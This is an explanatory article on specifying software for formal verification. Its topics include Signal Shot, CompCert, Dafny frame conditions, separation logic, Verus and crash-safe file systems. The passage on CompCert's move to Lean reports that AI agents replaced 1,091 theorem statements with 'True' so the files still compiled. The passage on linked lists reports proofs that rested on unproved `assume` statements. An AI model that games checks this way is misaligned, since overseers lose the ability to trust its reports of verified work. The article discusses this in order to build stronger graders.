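Signal Shot is a public project to verify the Signal protocol, which protects messages in Signal and WhatsApp, together with its Rust code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, runs it jointly with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Tegmark presented the plan in Paris on 20 April 2026 in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026). In the first stage, one group specifies the protocols and their security properties while another verifies individual Rust functions. The second stage connects the two efforts, and the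 third covers managing sessions and combining several protocols.

Tegmark's slides include a specification from the function group. The function takes a large number stored in five 64-bit pieces and reduces it. The specification has no preconditions, and its postconditions are that each piece of the output is below a bound, the output equals the input modulo a fixed prime, and the output as a whole is below a bound. According to the slides, people write such specifications and AI agents can write the proofs.

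The project had some earlier work to build on. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for the core of a new part of Signal's code. The proofs run whenever an engineer changes that code. Cryspen also offered its tools to Signal Shot in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), and Tegmark lists Bhargavan as a collaborator.

In June, Lean FRO still described Signal Shot as a moonshot. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger result on the same code, saying that its AlphaProof Code system had verified libsignal, Signal's main code library. Tegmark had not listed DeepMind among the collaborators, but two of the DeepMind researchers behind the result, Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library that Signal Shot uses.

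According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in four weeks. The theorems cover properties such as protecting messages sent before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. They apply to the compiled program for 64-bit Arm processors, so they don't depend on the Rust compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the machine code follows it.

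According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions are correct, and it doesn't cover the rest of the application or every kind of phone. Libraries such as SymCrypt include proofs for functions of this kind, but combining them with this proof would require matching specifications.

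DeepMind also tested whether its specification was too weak by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. As with VERINA's wrong outputs, this test can't reveal a missing requirement that neither bug violates. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the analysis found no new flaws in the code it covered.

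### Formats, instruction sets and access rules

Programs that read binary data, such as network messages, also have a natural specification. Microsoft Research's EverParse and Vest, a newer library for Rust, both start from a description of the format. A simple format might consist of one byte that gives a length, followed by that many bytes of data. The bytes 2, 7, 9 then encode the data 7, 9, while 3, 7, 9 is invalid because one byte is missing. Two laws connect the parser, which turns bytes into values, and the serializer, which turns values into bytes:

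- parse(serialize(*v*)) = *v* for every value *v*
- serialize(parse(*b*)) = *b* for every valid string of bytes *b*

The second law rules out two encodings of the same value, which attackers can sometimes use to get a message past a check. These laws and the format description could be used to grade any parser and serializer that an AI model writes, and they are much shorter than the code. Internet standards often include part of this specification already. For example, the standard for TLS, which secures web connections, defines its messages in a small notation of its own. This kind of specification covers only the structure of the data, so a well-formed bank transfer can still name the wrong account.

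Processor manufacturers and standards groups specify instruction sets. Arm publishes a machine-readable definition of its instructions, the open RISC-V design has an official formal model, and the standard for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run, includes formal rules for every instruction. These definitions can specify an emulator or interpreter, with each instruction's rule serving as a postcondition. Proofs about machine code also need them as an environment model.

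These descriptions are long, so a team usually formalises only the instructions its program uses. In s2n-bignum, the processor model is part of the trusted base. DeepMind had AI agents write Lean definitions of Arm instructions, and Ho and colleagues copied descriptions of special instructions from manufacturers' manuals. Mistakes do occur at the boundary between program and processor. The libcrux bug that Bhargavan called his own was in replacement code for a processor-specific instruction.

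Access control is different because its specification can be both short and complete. Cedar is a language from Amazon for rules about who may do what in an application. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. Amazon's developers wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model. They test the production Rust code against the model on large numbers of random requests, so the proofs apply only indirectly to the Rust code.

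Cedar's specification defines how to apply a company's rules, but not what the rules should be. A manager has to decide whether contractors may read payroll records, and a verifier can then check that no combination of rules lets them do so. As with the table of discounts, there may be no plainer specification than the rules themselves.

### An existing program as the specification

Most software has no standard behind it, but much of it has a predecessor. If people trust the old program, the specification of its replacement fits on one line:

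new(*x*) = reference(*x*) for every allowed input *x*

The allowed inputs exclude those on which the reference crashes or has no defined result. Nobody has to describe what the program is for, so this works even for code whose purpose is hard to state.

Requiring equality with the reference can be too strict. Suppose the reference sorts records by surname, and the input is Smith (Ann), Jones (Raj), Smith (Bob). The reference returns Jones (Raj), Smith (Ann), Smith (Bob). A faster replacement might return Jones (Raj), Smith (Bob), Smith (Ann). Both lists satisfy the two sorting clauses, but the second does not satisfy the equation.

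The grader can check that the program's result and the reference's satisfy a looser relation than equality. For a sort by surname, the two results must have the same surname at every position and contain the same records, each the same number of times. If the reference sorts correctly, any program that satisfies this relation does too. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that takes some of the work that the reference was supposed to save. For example, plain equality is the right check if users rely on records with the same surname staying in their original order.

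The larger drawback is that the new program must copy the old one's bugs. If the old program applies a discount twice, a correct replacement fails the check. The specification is also as long as a program, so reviewers can't confirm that it is right by reading it, as they can with the two clauses for sorting. They have to rely on experience with the old program instead.

Some flaws don't affect the output, so equality with the old code neither requires nor forbids them. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes KyberSlash, a timing flaw in widely used code for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. The code divided secret numbers, and the time a division takes can depend on the numbers. A new version could agree with the old code on every output and still leak secrets this way. Bhargavan's team found the flaw while verifying its own Rust code, using a check that forbids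 such operations on secret values.

### Proving that two programs agree

The usual proof method is simulation, which follows two programs step by step and shows that they stay in matching states. For example, a reference loop might add up 4 × *i* for each *i* from 0 to *n* − 1. The new version avoids the multiplication by keeping a second number *k*, which starts at 0. On each pass, it adds *k* to the total and then increases *k* by 4.

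The proof uses a relation between the two states in which both programs have the same *i* and the same total, and *k* = 4 × *i*. This holds at the start, when all the numbers are 0. If it holds before a pass, both programs add the same amount, and afterwards *k* + 4 = 4 × (*i* + 1), so it holds again. When the loops stop, the totals are equal. The relation serves as a loop invariant, but the proof doesn't require a formula for the total. Comparing two similar programs can therefore be much easier than proving that either one meets an independent specification.

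When a compiler translates a program, the source program is the specification of the compiled one. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French institute Inria built CompCert, a C compiler, and proved its translation correct in Rocq. They formally defined C and assembly language, and wrote a simulation proof for each stage of the compiler. The first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines. By Leroy's count, about a tenth of them defined the languages, about a seventh were the compiler, and the rest were proof.

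*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a main theorem that covers all programs at once. If the compiler succeeds on a program, then everything the compiled program can visibly do is something the C program could have done. The theorem has to be a refinement like this because C leaves some choices open. For example, when an expression calls two functions, C doesn't fix which call happens first, so if both functions print something, either order is correct and the compiler picks one. If the C program does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the theorem doesn't restrict what the compiled program does from that point on.

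Because the theorem applies only "if the compiler succeeds", a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. The theorem also doesn't require the compiled program to be fast. Users learn from ordinary tests and measurements whether the compiler accepts their programs and how fast the compiled programs run.

The condition is useful, though, because it allows the compiler to check its own work during each run. One of the hardest stages decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. CompCert's developers wrote a separate validator that compares this stage's output with its input, and proved that the validator never approves a wrong result. They left the procedure that chooses the registers unproved. If the validator rejects the output, compilation fails. The same approach could suit AI-written code,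 because the code can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it.

CompCert's theorem has served as a grading condition for an AI agent. Wang and colleagues first moved the compiler from Rocq to Lean, with one expert directing many AI agents over about six weeks. They then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version to make the compiled programs faster, provided that the theorem still held. On 29 small test programs, the agent's Lean compiler cut running time by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and its Rocq compiler by 2.3%. The agent could rearrange the compiler freely because the theorem doesn't specify how the compiler works. Wang and colleagues caution that a single run on each version can't separate the effect of the language from other causes.

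The move to Lean also showed that reusing a specification in another prover is risky. The first audit of the translation found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and the Lean files had still compiled. The reviewers restored the statements before large-scale work on the proofs began. Wang and colleagues later tested the new compiler against the old one. The two produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared at the higher optimization level, but no proof connects the two versions. Reservoir's *Bignum-Lean* describes a similar effort to move s2n-bignum from HOL Light to Lean.

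Equivalence proofs also suit translations of old C code into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors found in C programs. The original C function serves as the reference, and a tool first has to express both programs in one logic. C functions often take pointers, which are memory addresses that may overlap or be invalid, whereas ordinary Rust references rule out most such cases. The proof therefore needs a relation between C's memory and Rust's values, and a precondition that excludes inputs for which the C code's behaviour is undefined.

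Microsoft moved SymCrypt's SHA-3 and ML-KEM code from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues proved that the Rust code meets the published standards, so their theorems don't depend on the C version being right. They also found minor flaws in the deployed Rust code. Most old C code has no published standard, so the choice is between trusting the old program and writing a new specification.

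## How is a program that changes memory specified?

Old C functions, like much everyday software, often deliver their result by changing memory instead of returning a value. A function that moves money between accounts or removes an item from a queue may return nothing. Its specification has to describe memory before and after the call. Unlike the specification of a function that only returns a value, it must also state which memory stays the same and allow for two names that refer to the same place in memory.

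### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a program has three accounts in memory, *a*, *b* and *c*, holding 100, 50 and 500. Transferring 30 from *a* to *b* should leave 70, 80 and 500. The obvious specification has two postconditions, that *a* ends with 30 less than before and *b* with 30 more. A program that makes both changes and then sets *c* to 0 also satisfies it, because neither postcondition constrains *c*.

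The gap also causes trouble when the transfer function is correct. A verifier checks one function at a time, and when it checks code that calls the transfer, it uses only the transfer's specification. So if *c* held 500 before the call, the verifier can't prove that it still does afterwards.

Adding "*c* is unchanged" fixes this one case. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, uses the same fix on a method that increases one of two counters, but rejects it as a general technique, partly because a method doesn't have access to every variable that its callers can access. The number of such statements also grows quickly. *AutoFrame* (2018) quotes a 1969 article on artificial intelligence by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, which says that *n* actions and *m* properties may need *m* × *n* statements about what doesn't change. By that formula, 50 functions and 200 variables may need 10,000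 statements.

The usual solution is a frame condition, which lists what a function may change and requires everything else to stay the same. In Dafny, the frame condition is the `modifies` line:

```
method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, n: int)
  requires a != b
  requires 0 <= n <= a.balance
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - n
  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + n
```

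Here `old` means the value before the call, and `requires` marks a precondition. Dafny now rejects the program that clears *c*.

The first precondition deals with aliasing, which means that two names refer to the same place in memory. Without it, a caller could transfer 30 from *a* to *a*. The postconditions would then require a balance of 70 and of 130 at once, so no program could meet them, and the specification would be too strong. What happens in practice depends on how the programmer wrote the function:

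| Program and call | First account | Second | Third | Both postconditions hold? | Frame condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, *a* to *b* | 70 | 80 | 500 | yes | yes |
| Program that also clears *c*, *a* to *b* | 70 | 80 | 0 | yes | no |
| Subtracts, then reads the balance again and adds, *a* to *a* | 100 | 50 | 500 | no | yes |
| Reads both balances first, then writes both, *a* to *a* | 130 | 50 | 500 | no | yes |

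The last program increases the customer's balance by 30 when it should stay the same. Depending on whether customers should be allowed to pay themselves, the specification's writer can forbid the call, as above, or allow it and add a postcondition that the balance stays the same when *a* and *b* are one account. With that postcondition, the program in the third row is correct and the one in the fourth is not.

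### Dafny: naming what may change

A `modifies` clause names objects or sets of objects. According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, a method's frame is the union of these sets, plus any objects the method creates. Without the clause, the method may not change any existing object, so forgetting it makes the specification too strong rather than too weak. The clause can also allow too much. For example, `modifies a, b` lets the transfer change an account owner's name, unless the writer narrows the clause to the balance field or adds a postcondition about the name.

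A function used in a specification needs a `reads` clause, which lists the memory its value depends on. Suppose a predicate CanPay(*c*) is true when *c* holds at least 400, and its `reads` clause lists only *c*. The transfer's `modifies` clause lists only *a* and *b*. If the caller knows that *c* is neither of them, Dafny concludes that the transfer does not change CanPay(*c*). *Dafny* (2014) credits the `reads` and `modifies` clauses with making it possible to verify one method at a time.

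A linked list needs something more flexible. Its nodes, each holding a value and the address of the next node, are scattered through memory, and the specification's author can't know how many there will be. Dafny programmers therefore give each list a ghost variable, usually called `Repr`, that holds the set of all its objects, and they name this set in the `modifies` clause. This method is called dynamic frames because the set changes as the program runs.

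Suppose one list's set of nodes contains *p* and *q*, and another's contains *r*. Appending to the first list may change *p* and *q* and create a new node *s*. The second list doesn't change because the two sets have no node in common. To keep the sets separate for later appends, the specification of append must also state that any node added to the first list's set is `fresh`, meaning newly created. Otherwise, one append could add *r* to that set, and a later append could change the second list without violating any specification.

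These conditions are repetitive. The 2019 paper *A First-Order Logic with Frames* describes explicit frame annotations as verbose and tedious. The course slides *Software Specification* explain a Dafny option that writes many of them automatically.

### Separation logic: describing only the memory in use

John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to make such conditions unnecessary. Its basic statement is the points-to assertion *x* ↦ *v*, which means that the memory in question is a single cell at address *x* with contents *v*. The separating conjunction *P* ∗ *Q* means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where *P* is true of one part and *Q* of the other. The transfer then looks like this, with the precondition in the first pair of braces and the postcondition in the second:

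{*a* ↦ 100 ∗ *b* ↦ 50} transfer(*a*, *b*, 30) {*a* ↦ 70 ∗ *b* ↦ 80}

The precondition does not need to state separately that *a* and *b* differ. If they were the same address, one cell would have to be in both parts, so the precondition would be false and no caller could prove it.

The third account comes in through the frame rule:

> If {*P*} *C* {*Q*} holds, then {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*} also holds, provided that *C* doesn't assign to any variable that appears in *R*.

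Taking *c* ↦ 500 as *R* gives *a* ↦ 70 ∗ *b* ↦ 80 ∗ *c* ↦ 500 after the transfer. The rule works because, in separation logic, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} also requires that *C* never touch existing memory outside the part that *P* describes. A transfer that clears *c* therefore fails the two-account specification, even though *c* doesn't appear in it.

An ordinary "and" between statements about memory is not enough, because it allows both statements to be about the same address. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, gives the example of a command that writes 4 to address *x*. If *y* pointed to 3 beforehand, it still points to 3 afterwards only if *x* and *y* are different addresses.

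The separating conjunction can also express requirements that are hard to state about a return value. A function meant to copy a tree could return the address of the original, and the result would equal the original. Reynolds's postcondition is that the original and the copy occupy separate memory, which rules this out for any tree that takes up memory. A later review by O'Hearn, also called *Separation Logic*, specifies a function that deletes a tree. The precondition is that memory holds the tree, and the postcondition is that this part of memory is empty, so a program that leaves a node unfreed fails.

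Separation logic is harder to use when parts of a structure overlap. If two branches of a tree share a node, the frame rule can't be used to prove that copying one branch leaves the other unchanged. Reynolds had to strengthen the specification to require that everything true of the existing memory before the copy remains true after it. Later researchers extended the logic to concurrent programs, which the section on concurrent software covers.

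### Rust: ownership as a frame condition

In Rust, every value has one owner. Other code can borrow the value through references, but at any moment it can have either several read-only references or one that can change it. The compiler's borrow checker rejects code that breaks this rule. A transfer function that takes two changeable references therefore can't receive the same account twice, and ordinary safe code can't reach a third account that it didn't receive.

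Verus builds on this by representing a changeable reference as two plain values, one from before the call and one from after, with no model of memory (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, *Verus*, 2023). The Verus specification of the transfer needs neither the condition that *a* and *b* differ nor a `modifies` clause, but the borrow checker becomes part of the trusted base. *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) makes the connection with separation logic explicit for Cogent, another language with strict rules about sharing. It expresses the frame conditions that Cogent's types guarantee in a single separation-logic specification.

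Ownership doesn't help tell apart items in the same collection. Suppose the three accounts are stored in one array, [100, 50, 500], and the transfer takes the array and two positions. The array has one owner, but the type checker can't determine whether the two positions are equal. The writer must again require that they differ, and add a postcondition that every other position keeps its value. Much software identifies records by number in this way.

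A doubly linked list doesn't fit single ownership either, because a node's two neighbours both point to it. Rust programmers can instead use raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track. Verus pairs each raw pointer with a ghost permission, which exists only in the proof and which the program can't copy. Reading or writing through the pointer requires the permission, which also records what the memory holds, much like a points-to assertion. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so code that later tries to read that memory won't compile.

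### Linked structures: an abstract sequence and an invariant

The user of a list cares about the values and their order, not their memory addresses. A good specification therefore describes a list by an abstract value, usually a sequence, and each operation by its effect on that sequence. In the Verus example, the postcondition of appending *v* is that the new sequence is the old one with *v* at the end.

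A representation invariant ties the sequence to the pointers. For the doubly linked list, it requires the following:

- The list's head is the first node and its tail is the last, or both are absent if the list is empty.
- Each node points forward to the node after it and back to the node before it, with nothing beyond either end.

Every operation may assume the invariant at the start and must restore it by the end. The invariant is needed because it can catch errors that the postcondition misses. For example, a faulty function might remove 2 from the doubly linked list 1, 2, 3 by making 1 point forward to 3 but leaving 3 pointing back to the removed node. The list is then 1, 3 when read forwards and 3, 2, 1 when read backwards. If the specification reads the sequence forwards, the postcondition "the sequence is now 1, 3" holds, but the invariant fails because 3 should point back to 1.

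An invariant can be wrong, but some mistakes are easy to notice. If a clause is missing, the proofs of later operations tend to fail. If the invariant is impossible to satisfy, every operation is trivially correct, but the function that creates an empty list can't establish it.

Loops over linked structures need the same connection. Reynolds's main example reverses a list in place by moving nodes, one at a time, from a list *i* to a list *j*:

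| Passes completed | List *i* | List *j* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | empty |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The loop invariant is that reversing *i* and appending *j* gives the reversed original. If the original list is 1, 2, 3, then after one pass *i* is 2, 3 and *j* is 1, which gives 3, 2 followed by 1. The two lists must also share no nodes, or the program would go wrong. Ordinary logic needs a further clause about which nodes are reachable from where, and another to protect an unrelated third list. In separation logic, each list is one more term joined by ∗.

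### Eleven lists and one specification

An abstract sequence hides how a list works, so one specification should serve many implementations. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, September 2026) reports a first attempt at this. It pairs a single abstract description of a doubly linked list, with eight operations, with eleven Rust implementations. Four allocate each node separately, four keep the nodes in an array and link them by position, and three keep them in a map. The goal is to verify all eleven, but so far the team has tried to verify only three.

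The description was good enough for programmers but not precise enough for a verifier. It defines the next node after *t* as the one whose previous node is *t*, and defines the previous node in terms of the next. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 would satisfy these two definitions alone just as 1, 2, 3, 4 would, as long as the forward and backward links agree. The description also doesn't require a deletion to free memory.

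The team concentrated on an array version. Claude wrote the Verus specification and proofs, at first with 75 `assume` statements, which make Verus accept claims without proof. Several rounds of work reduced these to 11. Verus then reported 45 items verified and no errors, but all 11 assumptions were about the step from the chain of links to the abstract sequence. The proof therefore assumed the connection that gives the specification its meaning.

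Antoneac and colleagues next wrote a skill, which is a folder of instructions and examples for an AI agent. The skill forbids weakening a specification to make a proof succeed. In the results below, an axiom is a function or lemma whose specification Verus accepts without proof.

| Implementation | Model | Assumptions | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
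| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

The last two rows contain no assumptions, but the axioms cover the operations that change the list, so a bug in the standard list's code would go unnoticed.

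The two runs with neither assumptions nor axioms also differ in what they prove. The 1,539-line version specifies the exact order of the nodes after each change. The 2,259-line version specifies only which nodes are in the list and which come first and last, so an append that also shuffled the middle would satisfy it. Counting assumptions doesn't reveal this weakness. These are single runs with different models and prompts, and the team itself judged the specifications, so the table is weak evidence of which model is best.

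A grader can reject `assume` statements automatically, as the validation step in Vericoding does. Axioms are harder to ban, because a program that uses a library needs a specification of that library. The benchmark's builder can write those specifications into the task file beforehand, so the model can't choose its own.

### How well models handle such code

The largest recent test on C code used VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 functions from 60 programs and asked for the missing annotations. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. The rate was 51.2% for functions with simple pointer operations, 30.9% for those that needed recursive descriptions of lists or trees, and 11.4% for functions with loops.

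Most of the errors concerned memory bookkeeping. The study's example of appending a node to a list needs 16 lines of C and 34 lines of annotations. Many of the annotations mark where VeriFast should replace the statement "this is a list" with its definition, or the reverse. In a sample of failed functions, about half of the errors occurred where VeriFast lacked a fact about memory that it needed, and only 6% were errors of logic.

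The study also shows that specifications can be too weak when a model writes them. Each function came in three versions, one described in English and two with formal preconditions and postconditions. Of the 909 results from English, 114 had a weaker specification than the description required, compared with two of the 1,818 from formal input. The raters often disagreed about the English cases, so the figure of 114 is approximate.

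The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. All three are well behind current models, and each had one attempt without error messages. Antoneac and colleagues cite a much higher success rate for VeriStruct, a system that writes specifications, invariants and proofs for data structures in Verus, which verified 128 of 129 functions across eleven modules. The VeriStruct and VeriFast results aren't directly comparable, because Verus checks Rust code, and Rust's ownership rules remove much of the bookkeeping. VeriStruct also writes its own specifications, so its success rate doesn't show whether they are strong enough.

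Running the code can expose some bad specifications. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026), coding agents write small programs that call a function on many generated inputs to look for cases that contradict its draft specification. These programs can reveal a postcondition that the function violates, but not one that the specification omits.

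## How are files, networks and outside services put into a specification?

A program whose results must survive a power cut has to store them on a disk or send them to another machine, so its proof needs an environment model. The model represents the outside world as a mathematical state and gives each operation on it an assumed precondition and postcondition. The verifier checks the program against this model.

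Suppose the two accounts from the transfer example, holding 100 and 50, are stored in two disk blocks. In the simplest model, a disk is a table from block numbers to contents, a read returns an entry, and a write replaces one. The specification of the transfer and its proof then look just as they did for memory. But this model leaves out power failures, so a program can meet the specification even if a power failure could stop it after it subtracts 30 from one account and before it adds 30 to the other.

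### What must hold if the power fails

Chen, Ziegler and colleagues developed Crash Hoare Logic at MIT to verify a file system in Rocq (*Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, 2015). Real disks buffer recent writes and may store them in a different order, so the logic's disk model records, for each block, the last value written and the earlier values that might reappear after a crash.

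Suppose a block safely holds 100 and the program writes 70, then 40. A read returns 40, but after a crash the block may hold 100, 70 or 40. A "sync" operation waits until 40 is on the disk, which rules out 100 and 70. The model assumes that the disk writes each block completely or not at all.

A specification in this logic has a precondition, a postcondition and a crash condition, which must be true at every point where the power could fail. Without a sync, the transfer can leave four combinations after a crash:

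| First account | Second account | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | yes, the transfer never happened |
| 70 | 50 | no, 30 has disappeared |
| 100 | 80 | no, 30 has appeared from nowhere |
| 70 | 80 | yes, the transfer is complete |

Reordering the two writes doesn't help, so file systems use a log. The program writes both new values to a spare area of the disk and syncs. Next it writes a commit record, which fits in one block, and syncs again. It copies the values to their proper places only after that second sync, then syncs once more and clears the record. After a restart, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it repeats the copying. Otherwise it discards the log.

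The power can also fail during recovery. The recovery procedure's crash condition must therefore imply the procedure's precondition, so that it can run again from whatever state the crash left. With recovery included, the transfer's specification is that both accounts change if the call returns normally, and either both or neither change if the machine crashes.

### Saving a file

An editor that saves a file called `notes` by emptying it and writing the new text can lose both versions in a crash. Many programs instead write the new text to a temporary file, `notes.tmp`, and then rename that file to `notes`, which replaces the old one. A specification for saving could require the following:

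- If the save returns successfully, `notes` contains the new text.
- After a crash and recovery, `notes` contains either all of the old text or all of the new text.
- No file other than `notes` and `notes.tmp` changes.

If one call writes the whole text, a crash can leave these states:

| Power fails during | `notes` | `notes.tmp` |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the temporary file | old text | missing or empty |
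| Writing the text | old text | empty or new text |
| Renaming, before it takes effect | old text | new text |
| Renaming, after it takes effect | new text | missing |

All four meet the specification, though the first three may leave a temporary file behind. If that matters, the specification needs another clause requiring the program to delete the file when it next starts.

The table assumes that each file system call takes effect completely or not at all, and that its effect is on the disk by the time the call returns. FSCQ, the file system that Chen and colleagues built, guarantees both. Many file systems guarantee less. For example, ext4, a standard Linux file system, doesn't sync on every call by default. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, is vague about crashes, so Chen and colleagues had to choose a behaviour themselves.

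If a file system can store the renaming before it stores the text, a crash can leave `notes` empty or half written, which the specification forbids. The proof then fails until the programmer syncs the temporary file before renaming it. If the save must also survive a crash as soon as it returns, the program needs another sync after the renaming. A benchmark that grades AI-written code under stronger assumptions about the file system would accept the version without syncs, which is unsafe on this file system.

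### FSCQ and what its specification leaves open

FSCQ is a working file system that can run a mail server and the usual programming tools. It is 31,397 lines of Rocq, including the logic and its proof tools, and took several researchers about a year and a half. The small teaching operating system xv6 has a file system of similar design, written in about 3,000 lines of C. FSCQ ran nearly as fast as the xv6 file system, and about half as fast as ext4 when ext4 also had to write everything to disk before each call returned.

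Its most complicated specification, for renaming, describes the directories as a tree and defines the result with a few short functions that cut a branch from one place and attach it in another. The specification doesn't mention disk blocks, so a reader can check it without understanding the log.

The postcondition allows the call either to rename the file or to return an error and change nothing. It doesn't state when an error is justified, so a function that always returned an error would satisfy it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FSCQ's specification similarly permits an "out of space" error when space is available and often leaves the choice of error code open. These gaps are serious for a grader of AI-written code, because returning an error is much easier than renaming a file safely.

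The proofs rule out five of eight kinds of bugs known from other file systems. The five include mistakes in the log, cycles among directories and integer overflow. The proofs rule out lost disk space but not false reports of a full disk, and they don't cover the use of several processors at once. They also rely on parts that are assumed to be correct, including the disk model, the Haskell compiler and about 750 lines of unverified Haskell. To check these parts, Chen and colleagues recorded the disk writes of a small workload and constructed 320 states that a crash could have left. Recovery from these states gave 10 distinct results, all of which were judged acceptable on manual inspection.

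Qin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, later asked language models to write proofs for FSCQ. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, covered 38% of the proofs. The result measures only proof writing, because the theorems, the disk model and the code already existed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are also now old. In October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two of FSCQ's developers, used AI agents to verify the xv6 kernel against a model of the computer that includes power failures.

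In Verus, which has no separate crash condition, a writer can put the same requirement into the precondition of the disk's write operation. Verus then accepts a write only with a proof that every state a crash could leave would recover to an allowed one. In the transfer, it would reject a write to either account's own block unless the commit record was already safely on the disk. Researchers have used this method to verify key-value stores, which are simple databases that look up a value by its name. The method needs no new logic, so ordinary Verus tools can check the result.

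### A file system from written specifications, without proof

SYSSPEC (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*) generates a file system from specifications but doesn't prove anything about it. The specifications describe each module in structured English, with preconditions, postconditions and rules that must always hold. The wording is meant to be exact. For example, after a write, the file size must equal the larger of the old size and the sum of the offset and the length written. One language model writes the C code, another reviews it against the specification, and a test suite runs at the end.

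The result, SPECFS, has 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C. It follows the design of AtomFS, an earlier verified file system, and reuses some of its formal conditions. SPECFS failed 64 of 754 standard tests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to features they hadn't implemented. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced all 45 modules correctly, according to tests and manual inspection. With ordinary prompts that included the correct code of the neighbouring modules, Gemini reached 81.8%.

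A module's environment includes the other modules in the system, and a further experiment with DeepSeek shows how much it helps to specify what a module can rely on from them. Of the 40 modules without locks, 12 were correct when the specification gave only preconditions and postconditions. All 40 were correct when it also listed the functions and data structures that each module could rely on.

SPECFS keeps its files in memory, and Liu and colleagues don't consider crashes, so these results don't cover crash behavior, the hardest part of FSCQ's specification. English specifications can still help find errors. In *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), a language model writes them for existing programs and checks the code against them. This method found 522 new bugs, but it can't show that none remain.

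### Messages and traces

For a disk, the current contents usually matter more than the order of past operations. Chen and colleagues explored specifying whole sequences of disk operations but abandoned the approach. They found it cumbersome, partly because many rules, such as "no two files share a block", don't involve order. A program can't take back a message it has sent, so a specification for messages is usually a set of allowed traces, where a trace lists everything the program sent and received, in order.

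For example, a specification might allow a cash machine to pay out 30 only after the bank has reported a balance of at least 30. Two allowed traces are "ask for balance, receive 100, pay out 30" and "ask for balance, receive 20, refuse". A trace that starts with "pay out 30" is forbidden, even if the account turns out to have enough money.

In Rocq, an interaction tree represents such a program as a tree of events. Each event, such as asking for the balance, has one branch for every possible answer. After the answer 100, the next event is the payment, and after 20 it is the refusal. A server that never stops has an infinitely deep tree. To prove that the program meets its specification, the writer shows that every path through the tree is an allowed trace.

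The environment model determines which branches are possible. If the model includes no assumptions, the program must behave correctly for every answer from the bank, including a negative balance or an error message. Rules such as "the balance is never negative" make the proof easier, but each one is a claim about the bank that could be false.

Lean programs communicate with the outside world through a type called `IO`. Lean doesn't define what reading a file will return, so nobody can prove that it will return the text written earlier. One way around this is to write the program so that it works with any implementation of a few operations, such as "read" and "send". The proof then uses a mathematical model of those operations, while the running program uses the real ones. A person still has to make sure that the model matches the real operations.

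### When the model is wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three verified distributed systems, which are programs spread over several machines. The systems were IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both written in Rocq. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network, or in something that layer relied on. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

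Each of the eleven shim-layer bugs came from a false assumption. Five concerned communication, three the disk and three the limits of the machine. These are some of them:

| Assumption | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One network read returns a whole request | It returns part of one | Verdi's server crashed |
| Every message arrives exactly once | The network loses or repeats messages | Chapar's clients saw outdated or inconsistent data |
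| A log entry is written completely or not at all | A crash leaves half an entry | Verdi's server crashed whenever it tried to recover |
| If a saved file won't open, it doesn't exist | The error is temporary | Verdi's server ignored saved data |
| Messages can have any length | The network limits their size | Verdi's server stopped answering clients |
| Nested function calls never run out of memory | They do, on a very long list | Verdi's server crashed |

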